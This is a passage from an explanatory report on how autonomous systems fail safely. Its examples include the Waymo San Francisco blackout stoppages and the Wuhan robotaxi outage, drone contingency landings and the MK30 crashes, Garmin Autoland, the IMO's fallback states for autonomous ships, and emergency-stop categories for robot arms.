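From the third minute on, each new request takes at least two minutes to resolve, including 30 seconds of handling, so it counts as a stoppage event. There are 720 such events in the last 12 minutes of the surge. All 720 cars would eventually drive on, so the company could truthfully report no manual retrievals among them.

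The example leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. A waiting car sends no further requests, so a real queue levels off once enough of the fleet is in it. But stopped cars also make the assistants' work harder. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order may tell a car to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for an answer. If such complications raise the handling time from 30 to 45 seconds, the 20 assistants clear only about 27 requests a minute. That is below even the normal rate of arrivals, so the queue would keep growing after the surge ended.

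Waymo had 70 remote operators for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles across the country, KQED reported in March. If all 70 worked at once, each would cover about 43 vehicles, and with shifts the ratio is presumably worse. The company declined to tell the supervisors how many operators it has per vehicle in operation. Sharing operators between cities helps when only one city has trouble, because operators who would otherwise handle requests from elsewhere can answer that city's cars. It helps less as fleets grow, since the 829 vehicles in the blackout area would be more than a quarter of that national fleet.

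### The second queue

Emergency crews who wanted a car moved had to wait in a phone queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were also handling the extra emergency calls from the public.

The hotline had failed before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted the company. This weakens Waymo's description of the blackout as a novel challenge, at least for the hotline.

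From 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, required companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. That should help a crew facing a single car. But in a blackout, the operator who answers may have no quick way to move the vehicle. A fire department official told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a vehicle, and firefighters then have to do it themselves.

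### How much congestion the cars caused

Waymo and the city disagree about what the stoppage figures mean. Waymo argues that the 1,593 events do not measure its effect on traffic, because they include stops caused by other drivers' erratic behaviour and by congestion, such as when a car waits behind another stationary vehicle. In its December post, the company said the main causes of the gridlock were the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals.

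This is partly convincing. Human drivers also get stuck when a third of a city loses its traffic lights, and the Commission's definition of a stoppage event leaves out who caused the stop. But a car that is only yielding or queuing has not had a stoppage event under that definition, so if Waymo's total includes such cars, the company counted more than the rule requires. Waymo responds that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews each stop.

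The city claims less than some of the news coverage did. SFMTA accepts that its staff cannot easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage, and that most emergency calls that day were unrelated to automated vehicles. It also says that its 42 incidents are an undercount, because employees put their normal duties ahead of paperwork. The number of cars that emergency crews had to move is also uncertain. Waymo knew of two, while the city's records list at least four.

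The incident at the substation doesn't fit Waymo's account very well. The company says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage, and that the requests surged at about 5 p.m. But one of its cars was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m. The backlog cannot explain that stop, which may have been an ordinary case of a single vehicle stopping in the wrong place.

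An analyst could settle much of this with the time, place and length of each stop. Companies already report these details to the Commission, but Waymo treats them as confidential, and the city has asked the Commission to reject such confidentiality claims. Until someone publishes the details, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the cars added to congestion that would have been serious anyway and, in a few documented cases, directly delayed emergency crews.

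### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

Three months later, passengers bore a larger share of the harm. Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of taxis at 100 or more.

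*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

How quickly passengers could reach staff varied widely. One passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, heard that the network had failed, and got out. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, another passenger pressed the button several times but was cut off each time, and made more than 20 calls before customer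 service answered. The journalist Zeyi Yang, quoted by Carscoops, spoke to someone who needed 30 minutes to reach a representative.

Yang posted a video of a crash, but police reported no injuries. That is weak evidence that the stops were safe. By the rough estimate for English motorways, one in a thousand live-lane stops leads to an injury collision, so a hundred stops would usually cause none. The rate on Chinese urban expressways may be higher or lower, and a stop of nearly two hours leaves much more time for a collision than most breakdowns do.

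### No published cause

The police's first assessment was a "system failure", a term that covers many possible causes. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the city would publish the results of its investigation, according to FintecDaily. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details. By early September the service was running again in parts of the city, but Baidu had still not explained what had gone wrong or what it had changed.

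The most specific explanation is unofficial. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days after the outage, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. It gives no source for this explanation, which does fit what the employee told the passenger about the network. It also reports several rear-end collisions.

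If that explanation is right, the two outages were different failures with similar results. In San Francisco, the cars could still reach their remote assistants, and more staff or fewer requests would have shortened the waits. In Wuhan, more assistants would not have helped, because the cars had lost their connection. Every car would have depended on the same link and responded to losing it in the same way, so a fallback that might be reasonable for one car with a bad signal would have stopped a hundred at once.

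### China's regulatory response

Chinese regulators responded to the Wuhan outage by restricting the growth of the whole industry. In April, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their programmes and strengthen monitoring, according to anonymous sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The authorities also stopped issuing new Level 4 licences. Companies could not add vehicles or expand to new cities. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan, but its competitors kept their existing services running.

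The industry-wide review finished in late June and licensing resumed gradually. Residents saw Apollo Go cars in Wuhan again from early July, some with safety drivers, and by early August passengers could order rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes these areas as mostly suburban, with simpler roads than the centre. Restarting there is sensible because a stalled car blocks fewer people. Without a published cause, outsiders cannot tell whether Baidu fixed the fault or only made another failure less disruptive.

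A freeze on licences limits how many cars can stop together but does not change how each car behaves. China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving might change that behaviour. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the industry ministry announced the standard in August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode, and models that already have approval get until August 2028 to comply, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The agency also reports that a Level 4 system must manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself.

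*China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, described a draft in April that still allowed remote assistance when the system cannot handle a situation, such as a collision or a malfunction. The draft also required companies to monitor the communication link. According to 数智研究社's summary, the version that went forward for approval in June requires the car to carry out a reasonable strategy of its own when the link is unstable or assistance fails.

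The standard's effect will depend on what an assessor accepts as reasonable. A car can also brake to a halt on an elevated road without a connection. If that satisfies the standard, the next lost connection could stop a whole fleet at once, as one may have done in Wuhan.

### Reducing shared stops

The cheapest improvement is to send fewer requests. In the hypothetical queue, cutting the surge from 60 requests a minute to 40 prevents the backlog entirely. Hiring ten more assistants would also prevent it, but they would have little to do the rest of the year. Waymo has chosen to reduce requests, and can now mark a region as having a power outage so that its cars there account for dark traffic signals and request confirmation less often.

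Whether removing the checks is safe depends on how often the assistants used to refuse requests. If they approved almost every one, the checks mostly added delay. If they stopped one car in fifty from entering an intersection at the wrong moment, removing the checks would reduce congestion but cause more collisions. Waymo's total of 7,000 crossings doesn't show which is the case, because it includes both cars that asked first and cars that went ahead without asking.

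Marking a region also requires someone to notice the blackout and a working connection to tell the cars. A car that has lost its connection needs permission to act by itself. It might wait a set time for an answer and then, if the way is clear, cross the intersection and park on the far side. It doesn't need permission to finish the trip, since leaving the intersection removes most of the obstruction.

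Local authority also carries a fleet-wide risk, because every car runs much the same software. If that software misjudges a certain kind of intersection, every car may misjudge it in the same way. A person who checks each crossing is slow but might notice the mistake. That is a good reason to keep confirmations for scenes the cars seldom meet and drop them for scenes the company has tested thoroughly, such as a dark signal at a simple crossroads.

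The remaining measure is to withdraw the fleet early. In the invented example, a company that stops the surge after three minutes has 60 cars in the queue instead of 300. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On 20 December such an alert might have sounded at about 5 p.m., nearly an hour before the company suspended service. An alert based on the number of dark signals could have sounded in the early afternoon, while the assistants still had time to help cars reach a parking place. It would also sound in many small outages that the fleet could handle, so it might be better if the alert first slowed the arrival of new cars in the area and recalled the rest only if the outage spread.

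San Francisco's emergency and fire departments want their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software. They sent two such messages within five minutes of the call-out near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. Waymo's representative would not commit to the change at the March hearing. SFMTA has also asked the Commission to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to have companies test them in exercises with local agencies.

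Those plans would have to cover the passengers too. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that accounts for mass dependence on automated vehicles, as well as overwhelmed assistants and blocked roads. If a city's residents had largely given up their own cars, recalling the robotaxis in an earthquake would clear the streets for ambulances but leave many people without a way to evacuate.

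## Drones, aircraft and ships that have no state of rest

The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan stayed where they were, because a parked car needs no power, connection or working software to keep still. The usual case for stopping depends on this. But a drone stays in the air only while its motors run, and a ship without propulsion drifts with the wind and current, so switching either one off leaves it moving without control.

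### What it takes to stay in one place

A multirotor is a drone with several upward-facing propellers, which hovers by pushing air downwards. In the simplest theory of rotors, the least power this takes is

*P* = √(*W*³ / 2*ρS*),

where *W* is the drone's weight, *ρ* the density of the air and *S* the total area the propellers sweep. A 2 kg drone with four propellers, each 25 cm across, needs about 125 watts, before any losses in the motors and blades. On a roof it would need none. While it hovers, the rate of harm *r* is close to zero, but it jumps when the battery runs out. Hovering therefore buys time, at the price of energy the drone may need to reach a better place.

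A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them, so it has to circle while it waits. At 20 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the circle is about 140 metres across, and all of it has to be clear of masts, hills and other aircraft.

If its engine fails, the aircraft can glide, using its height to gain time. In one accident report, the U.S. Air Force describes an MQ-9A, a large remotely piloted aircraft, whose engine lost its torque within a second. The crew spent the next 16 minutes trying to restore thrust as the aircraft descended. Another MQ-9A, whose engine failed in August 2025, attempted an automatic restart five seconds later, according to a separate U.S. Air Force report. That attempt failed, as did a second automatic attempt and the crew's first two manual ones. A small drone has much less time. If it glides from 120 metres at 20 m/s and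 travels 10 metres forward for each metre it drops, it reaches the ground in about a minute.

A ship does better, since it floats without power, but it drifts. Suppose a ship loses propulsion three nautical miles from rocks and drifts towards them at two knots. It has 90 minutes. A tug 20 nautical miles away, travelling at 12 knots, needs 100. In a harbour the margin may be only minutes. The cargo ship Dali, which had a conventional crew, lost power as it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, the accident on the cover of NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. (NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

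### Responses to a fault in the air

Drone designers mostly plan for the loss of the radio link, satellite positioning, battery charge or a motor. They have fairly few responses available, and each relies on something the fault may have taken away.

| Response | What it assumes | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | The problem will clear before the energy runs out, and the drone can measure its position | It drifts into an obstacle, or falls when the battery is empty |
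| Return home | The drone knows where it is, has enough charge and has a clear route | It hits something on the way, or a headwind drains the battery over houses |
| Land here | The ground below is clear and firm | It comes down on a person, a road, water or a cable |
| Divert to a prepared site | The site is within reach and still as the map shows it | It fails on the way, perhaps over more people than it started above |
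| Open a parachute | The drone is high enough for the canopy to open | It drifts with the wind and nobody can steer it |
| Cut the motors | The drone has landed, or a fall here would hurt nobody | It hits the ground at full falling speed |

A drone that loses its radio link often still works properly otherwise. It can wait briefly for the link to come back and then return home, typically by climbing to a preset height and flying straight to its launch point. This works if nothing on the way is taller than that height. In October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. There is no sign that either drone was returning after a lost link, but one doing so could hit a new crane in the same way. Interference could also cut the link to a whole fleet, and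 the drones might all climb to the same height and converge on the same base.

Losing satellite positioning rules out more fallback actions. The drone can no longer find its way home reliably, and it cannot hover in place against the wind if it cannot measure its drift. A downward-facing camera can help measure drift at low height, but it works less well over water or in the dark. The drone can often still stay level and descend slowly, but it lands wherever the wind has carried it.

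A drone with a low battery can still determine its position but has little time to act on it. The fallback also uses energy, so the alert must come early enough for the drone to complete it. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023) describes a test of Amazon's earlier MK27-2 in which someone had installed a battery without enough charge. The drone made a practice delivery, began to climb, detected low voltage and started an "urgent land maneuver". The battery ran out before the drone reached the ground, and the crash damaged all four wings. Landing at once was probably the right choice, but the drone should not have taken off with that battery.

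If one motor fails, a drone with six can often keep flying, but a drone with four may only be able to descend under partial control while spinning. If a drone loses all lift, a parachute may be the only option. Descending under a parachute at 6 m/s from a height of 60 metres takes ten seconds, during which a wind of 8 m/s carries the drone 80 metres sideways. The motors also have to stop before the parachute opens, or the propellers may cut its lines, so a parachute that opens by mistake also ends the flight.

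Even small drones can do serious harm when they fall. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a light show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, at which several drones went out of control and descended rapidly. One hit a child in the face and chest and caused serious injuries.

### Amazon's "safe contingent landing"

Amazon's MK30 drone has a version of "land here" in which it first looks for a clear spot. The drone takes off vertically, cruises on its wings and drops packages from the air. According to a noise study on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) website, it lands away from its base only in a "safe contingent landing". Unexpected weather, an obstacle, other air traffic or several simultaneous failures can trigger one, according to FLYING. The drone then switches back to vertical flight and scans its surroundings.

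In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*, Amazon compares the procedure to an airliner diverting to another airport when the weather changes. The comparison is generous, because an airliner diverts to a runway that people have surveyed and kept clear, while an MK30 may have to use its own sensors to choose a back garden to land in.

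The procedure seems to have worked in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, when an MK30 drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery. The drone made a contingent landing with some propeller damage, and nobody was hurt.

A drone on the ground is not at rest until its motors have stopped, as an earlier test showed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how Amazon staff in Pendleton, Oregon, deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area on 21 February 2025 and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended, as intended, but struck the cart on the way down. It came to a stop on the ground, then made an unplanned ascent, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB attributes the accident to the failure to keep clear of the cart but does not explain why the MK30 rose again.

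### The MK30 crashes of December 2024

Drones therefore need to detect that they have landed and then cut power, partly because a spinning propeller can injure anyone who comes close. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s cut their motors in mid-air at the same Oregon test range.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story, describes how the two drones crashed. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house, flown back to its landing pad and was 217 feet (66 metres) up when it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). No one was injured. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres would take 3.7 seconds and end at about 130 km/h.

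The investigation record supports the main part of this account. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of NTSB's entry for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, the false readings came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and caused the software to register that the drones had landed.

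The software update and the wrong altitude are well supported, but the trigger for the false readings is less certain. DroneDJ (2025), also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the update had made the lidar more sensitive and that rain then caused the errors. But FLYING notes that NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

Cutting the motors was the correct response for a drone on its landing pad, but it was disastrous at a height of 66 metres. The Cruise robotaxi made a similar error when it pulled over after what its software had classed as a side collision. Both machines carried out the fallback as its designers intended, but in a situation it wasn't meant for.

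A needless stop costs little on a conveyor, but a drone's software has to compare two very unequal errors. Let *q* be the probability that the drone is still flying, *F* the harm from cutting the motors in flight, and *G* the harm from leaving them running on the ground a little longer. Cutting them is the better choice only if

*q* × *F* < (1 − *q*) × *G*.

If *F* is 10,000 times *G*, the software needs more than 99.99% confidence that the drone has landed. One altitude reading can hardly justify that. Checking it against recent readings might help, since a drone that was 66 metres up a second ago cannot be on the ground now.

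Amazon's previous model had backup sensors for detecting a landing, but the company removed them for the MK30, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, another copy of the Bloomberg story. Amazon objected to the story. Whether a backup would have prevented the crashes depends on what it measured. A second lidar with the same software might have given the same false reading, just as the second drone repeated the first one's error. A switch that closes only under the drone's weight would have been much less likely to make that error.

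An unmanned cargo plane had a comparable accident three months later. RecallCheck's *PYKA INC PELICAN* reproduces the NTSB's finding that a software error put the aircraft into its take-off abort mode in Dixon, California, on 28 March 2025. The system reduced the throttle too early, and the plane landed hard. Reducing the throttle is a sensible way to abandon a take-off while the plane is on the runway with room to stop, but not once it needs its speed to stay in the air.

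### Choosing where to come down

A drone that has to land away from its base should choose the place where it is likely to do the least harm. This is usually a calculation about the people below. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the chance that a drone aiming for site *x* actually comes down at *y*, and *n*(*y*) the number of people per square metre there. Let *a* be the area in which it would hit someone, and *k* the chance that a person it hits is seriously hurt. The expected number of serious injuries is then

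*H*(*x*) = *k* × *a* × Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) × *n*(*y*),

summed over all the places where the drone might come down. The emptiest site is not always the best target, because the drone has to get there.

In an invented example, a damaged drone can land in a park directly below, with 5 people per 1,000 square metres, or try to reach a field with 0.1. The route to the field crosses a shopping street with 20. If the drone has a 10% chance of failing over the street, the field is better, because the average density where the drone comes down is about 2.1. At 30%, the average is about 6.1 and the park is better. The options are equal at about a one in four chance of failure. An uncontrolled fall onto the street would also do more damage than a controlled landing in the park, so the park becomes the better choice at a lower chance of failure than this.

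Poissant, Castano and Xu (2020) developed software that chooses where to bring a drone down after an engine or control surface fails. It uses glide equations to work out which places the drone can still reach. It then compares them using LandScan USA, a detailed population dataset, and controls the descent towards the safest one.

A population map does not show temporary gatherings, such as a school sports day in a normally empty field. Other researchers have tried to estimate where people are from mobile phone activity, which is more current but misses anyone without a phone. The drone may therefore need to check the area for people as it arrives.

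NASA designed its Safe2Ditch system to guide small drones to a safe landing site in an emergency. According to NASA's *Safe2Ditch Technology*, the system uses machine vision to check that the chosen site is clear as the drone approaches. In early flight tests, the system sent the drone to an alternative site if it detected someone at the first one.

Tests at NASA's Langley Research Center in April and May 2019 were harder because the system had only one site available. The engineers divided the site into quarters and drove a radio-controlled car in circles in one of them, and the drone was supposed to land in the opposite quarter. It did so in 13 of 19 flights, well above the success rate of about one in four expected from choosing a quarter at random. In the failed flights, the camera usually found the car, but errors in other sensor data caused the system to misjudge the car's position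 on the ground. A system meant to avoid people must therefore locate them accurately as well as detect them.

The Spanish company AERTEC tested a system for larger drones that lose their radio link and then have a second emergency that keeps them from reaching a planned landing area. Unmanned Systems Technology's *AERTEC Completes Testing of AI/ML Technologies for UAS Emergency Landings* (2022) reports that during three days of flights with simulated failures, the system used camera images to find possible landing areas away from buildings, roads and people. The article states that the system behaved as expected but gives no success rate, so the result is hard to compare with NASA's.

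Even a planned landing can fail if the map is wrong. NTSB Reports (2026) describes how an uncrewed Pyka Pelican Cargo hit a tree while descending to land. The tree was about 15 feet (4.6 metres) taller than those around it, and the operator's staff had missed it when they planned the flight. The aircraft carried no lidar or similar sensor that could have detected the tree and triggered an abort. In an emergency, a drone may have to land at a site that nobody has checked nearly as carefully.

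### Automatic landing with people on board

A small plane whose only pilot loses consciousness has the same problem as a drone without a radio link. Garmin designed Autoland for this case. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands without human help. Garmin confirmed in a statement reported by King Air Magazine that the system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. The plane was a Beechcraft King Air B200 built in 1984 and fitted with Autoland in February 2025.

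The plane had taken off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's statement, quoted by The Air Current, it suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. At that height, a person without extra oxygen may be able to think clearly for only a few minutes. Autoland and a related emergency descent mode engaged automatically when the cabin pressure fell too far. The system flew the plane to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely, broadcasting its position and reporting "pilot incapacitation" on the way.

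Neither pilot was incapacitated. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. An FAA statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) mentions the pilot's loss of communication with air traffic control but not the loss of pressure. Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the plane flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet.

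Like the MK30's software, Autoland had acted on a wrong conclusion about the situation, but its error did little harm. Landing at a nearby airport is a good response to a loss of cabin pressure whether or not the pilots are conscious, and conscious pilots can take back control if they disagree. Designers can prefer fallbacks that turn out tolerably even when the diagnosis is wrong, since they cannot rule out every wrong diagnosis.

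One landing is limited evidence. Two capable pilots were watching, so the flight did not show how the system performs when nobody can step in. It also ended at an airport with emergency crews and air traffic controllers, which few drones could rely on.

### Fallback states for autonomous ships

On 21 May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026). The code's full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines a fallback state as a predefined state that a ship enters when it cannot stay within its "operational envelope". The envelope describes what the whole ship can do and under what conditions, much as an operational design domain does for a single system. If one system leaves its design domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the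 ship is in a "degraded state" and can carry on.

Unlike SAE's minimal risk condition, a fallback state does not have to be a stop. A ship might slow down, hold its position with its thrusters, anchor or head for open water. Under the code, designers choose the fallback states and must list each one with the conditions for entering it. A ship can have several, and they can differ between phases of a voyage.

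The definition of a "fallback response" for ships is also broader than the one for cars. It covers entering the fallback state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it, whereas the rules for cars concentrate on entering it. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and the ship should face no "intolerable risk" while in the fallback state. If the risk assessment calls for it, a ship operating normally should always have at least two independent fallback states available.

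The code also covers several particular failures.

| Problem | What the code recommends |
|---|---|
| The connection to shore fails or gets worse | Enter a fallback state when necessary |
| The ship loses communication after a security incident | Enter a fallback state and be able to hold it until secure communication and control return |
| An attacker compromises the remote operations centre | Isolate the centre, then enter a fallback state or pass control to another location, possibly the ship itself |
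| A fire breaks out in a compartment directly linked to the ship's control | Keep the ship under control or enter a fallback state |
| The ship moves outside its envelope beyond any predefined fallback state | Activate a contingency plan |

Under the code, a ship should have enough machinery and electrical power to support a fallback state, since that state may require the ship to keep working. It should also be possible to drop the anchor automatically or from shore. These provisions address the weakness of stopping at sea more directly than the road rules address the dangers of stopping in traffic.

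The code for cargo ships took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary for now. According to gCaptain, the IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, the IMO will collect experience from ships that use the voluntary version.

The code sets no general minimum for how long a ship must be able to remain in a fallback state. An anchor holds only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed suitable, so it cannot help a ship in mid-ocean. A ship there can drift for a long time without hitting anything, but a tug may need days to reach it. The ship's designers would have to show that it can keep its lights, radio and pumps running for at least that long.

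## What an emergency stop does to robot arms and walking robots

Unlike a flying drone or a drifting ship, a robot arm bolted to a factory floor can stop and stay still. Its brakes can hold it in place for days without power. But how it stops matters if it is carrying a heavy load or someone's hand is under it. "Stop" can mean several different actions, and one that works well for an arm swinging through empty air may be a poor choice for an arm pinning someone to a table.

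### Stop categories and stop functions

IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, divides stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for users of its arms.

- **Category 0:** the robot loses power immediately.
- **Category 1:** the robot uses its motors to brake under control, and loses power once it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** the robot brakes under control and keeps its power on afterwards.

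The effect of a category 0 stop depends on the machine. Most industrial arms have brakes that close when the power is cut. A machine without brakes coasts to a stop, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns motor drive users to keep everyone out of the area until it has stopped moving. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm with brakes can still leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path.

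The categories describe how a machine stops, while a separate set of terms describes why. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the third edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A device that detects someone, such as a light curtain, typically triggers a protective stop. A normal stop is for everyday use. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, a normal stop should not make the robot unintentionally release its load, and it should discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

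An annex to the European version pairs the protective stop with the "operational stop" in EU machinery law, which may leave the motors powered as long as the machine monitors that it stays still. But *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, restricts category 2 stops, which also leave the motors powered, to changes of operating mode and rules them out for emergencies.

### A heavy load, a fast arm and a trapped hand

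The table applies the three categories to an arm in three situations.

| | Holding a heavy load | Moving fast | Pressing a hand against a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Brakes hold the arm, but the gripper may let go if it needs power | Usually stops soonest, possibly off its path | Brakes lock and the force remains |
| Category 1 | Gentler on the load, then the same as category 0 | Takes longer but stays on its path | May press further while braking, then locks |
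| Category 2 | Motors keep holding the load | Takes longer but stays on its path | Motors hold the position and the force, but can still back away |

The load can be a hazard even if the brakes work. If an arm carrying a 50 kg casting stops at 20 m/s², the gripper has to resist 1,000 newtons of sideways force as well as the casting's weight of about 490 newtons. A gripper that holds the casting securely in normal operation might throw it during an emergency stop. The gripper also needs its own way to hold the load without power. Under EU law, a power failure must not make a machine drop what it is holding, and ISO 10218-1 has corresponding clauses on position holding and power loss.

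Engineers choose between stopping a fast arm in the shortest distance and keeping it on a predictable path. An arm moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm if it brakes at 10 m/s² and 50 cm if it brakes at 4 m/s². The longer stop may still be safer if the arm stays on a path that its installers have kept clear. Engineers can also allow for the extra distance by placing the light curtain further from the arm. ISO 10218-1 has an annex on measuring stopping times and distances.

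The trapped hand is harder, because none of the three categories includes moving away.

### Why a locked arm keeps pressing

In an invented example, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s hits a hand lying on a table. The arm moves 5 mm in the 20 milliseconds it takes to detect the contact, then another 6 mm while braking at 5 m/s². If the hand and the arm together give way by 1 mm for every 25 newtons, the arm comes to rest pressing with about 280 newtons, roughly the weight of a 28 kg object. Once the brakes have locked, that force remains until someone moves the arm. Backing the arm away by 12 mm would remove it.

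The arm has come to rest, but *r* in the inequality from the first section is still high because the stopped arm is causing the harm. The exposure time *T* therefore has to be very short. A ten-minute wait might be tolerable for passengers in a car on a hard shoulder, but not for someone whose hand is under 280 newtons of force.

Clamping is also a common way for robots to hurt people. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) cites a report by the United Auto Workers union indicating that most injuries from robots involved a clamped body part. *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction* (Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues) names clamping and collisions as the two major hazards.

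Haddadin and colleagues simulated robots of different sizes hitting a clamped head at 2 m/s and braking as hard as they could until contact ended. The figures are peak contact forces.

| Robot | Force on the upper jaw | Force on the forehead |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight arm (14 kg) | 1.2 kN | 3.5 kN |
| Small industrial robot (KUKA KR3) | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN |
| Medium industrial robot (KR6) | 5.1 kN | 16.3 kN |
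| Large industrial robot (KR500, 2,350 kg) | 23.6 kN | 86.3 kN |

Every case except the lightweight arm against the forehead would break the bone. For the two larger robots, the paper's table gives a single figure for category 0 and category 1 stops, so the choice of stop made little difference. The robot was already too heavy and too fast when it touched the head. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and the model stops applying once a bone has broken. But in crash tests with a dummy that could move away, even the large robot at 2 m/s carried only about a 0.15% risk of serious head injury, though facial bones could still break.

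Slow arms can be dangerous too, if they are nearly straight. A nearly straight elbow works like a car jack, turning a modest torque into a large force over a short distance. For an arm with two equal links of length *l*, bent by an angle *β* at the elbow, a torque *τ* at the elbow produces a force along the arm of

*F* = *τ* / (*l* × sin(*β*/2)).

An arm with 50 cm links and 50 newton-metres of torque exerts 200 newtons when its elbow is bent by 60 degrees, but about 1,150 newtons at 10 degrees. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that, without collision detection, a slow, rigid version of their lightweight arm could break a clamped upper jaw once the arm came within 27 cm of being fully stretched. Detecting the contact at 10% of maximum torque and stopping instantly reduced this distance to about 2 cm. In a fuller simulation, with a more sensitive detector and an arm that pulled back after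 contact, the force stayed below the 660 newtons needed to break the bone.

### Comparing stop, yield and retreat

To respond to touching someone by doing more than stopping, a robot arm must first detect the contact. De Luca (2006) presented a way to detect contact without cameras or touch-sensitive skin. The arm's controller compares the momentum it expects from its own motors with the momentum it measures. It uses the difference to detect an outside force and the force's approximate direction, so the arm can move away.

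Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, compared five reactions to a collision on a lightweight arm with a torque sensor in every joint. To make the collisions repeatable, they built a sled with a mass and a spring to stand in for a human arm. The robot hit the sled at 0.4 m/s.

| Reaction | What the robot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carried on along its path | Kept pushing against the spring |
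| Stop | Held the position it had when it detected the collision | Moved at most 10 to 12 mm, but the sled bounced back and hit it again |
| Yield | Went limp, using its motors only to cancel its own weight | Moved further, but the force fell to zero within 400 ms |
| Yield with less inertia | Also used its motors to behave like a lighter arm | Much the same as yielding |
| Retreat | Moved in the direction it was being pushed | Withdrew fastest, but the sled hit it again and some force lingered |

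No reaction reduced the first peak in force, which passed in less than 25 milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues recommended combining the two best reactions, so that the arm retreats first and then goes limp.

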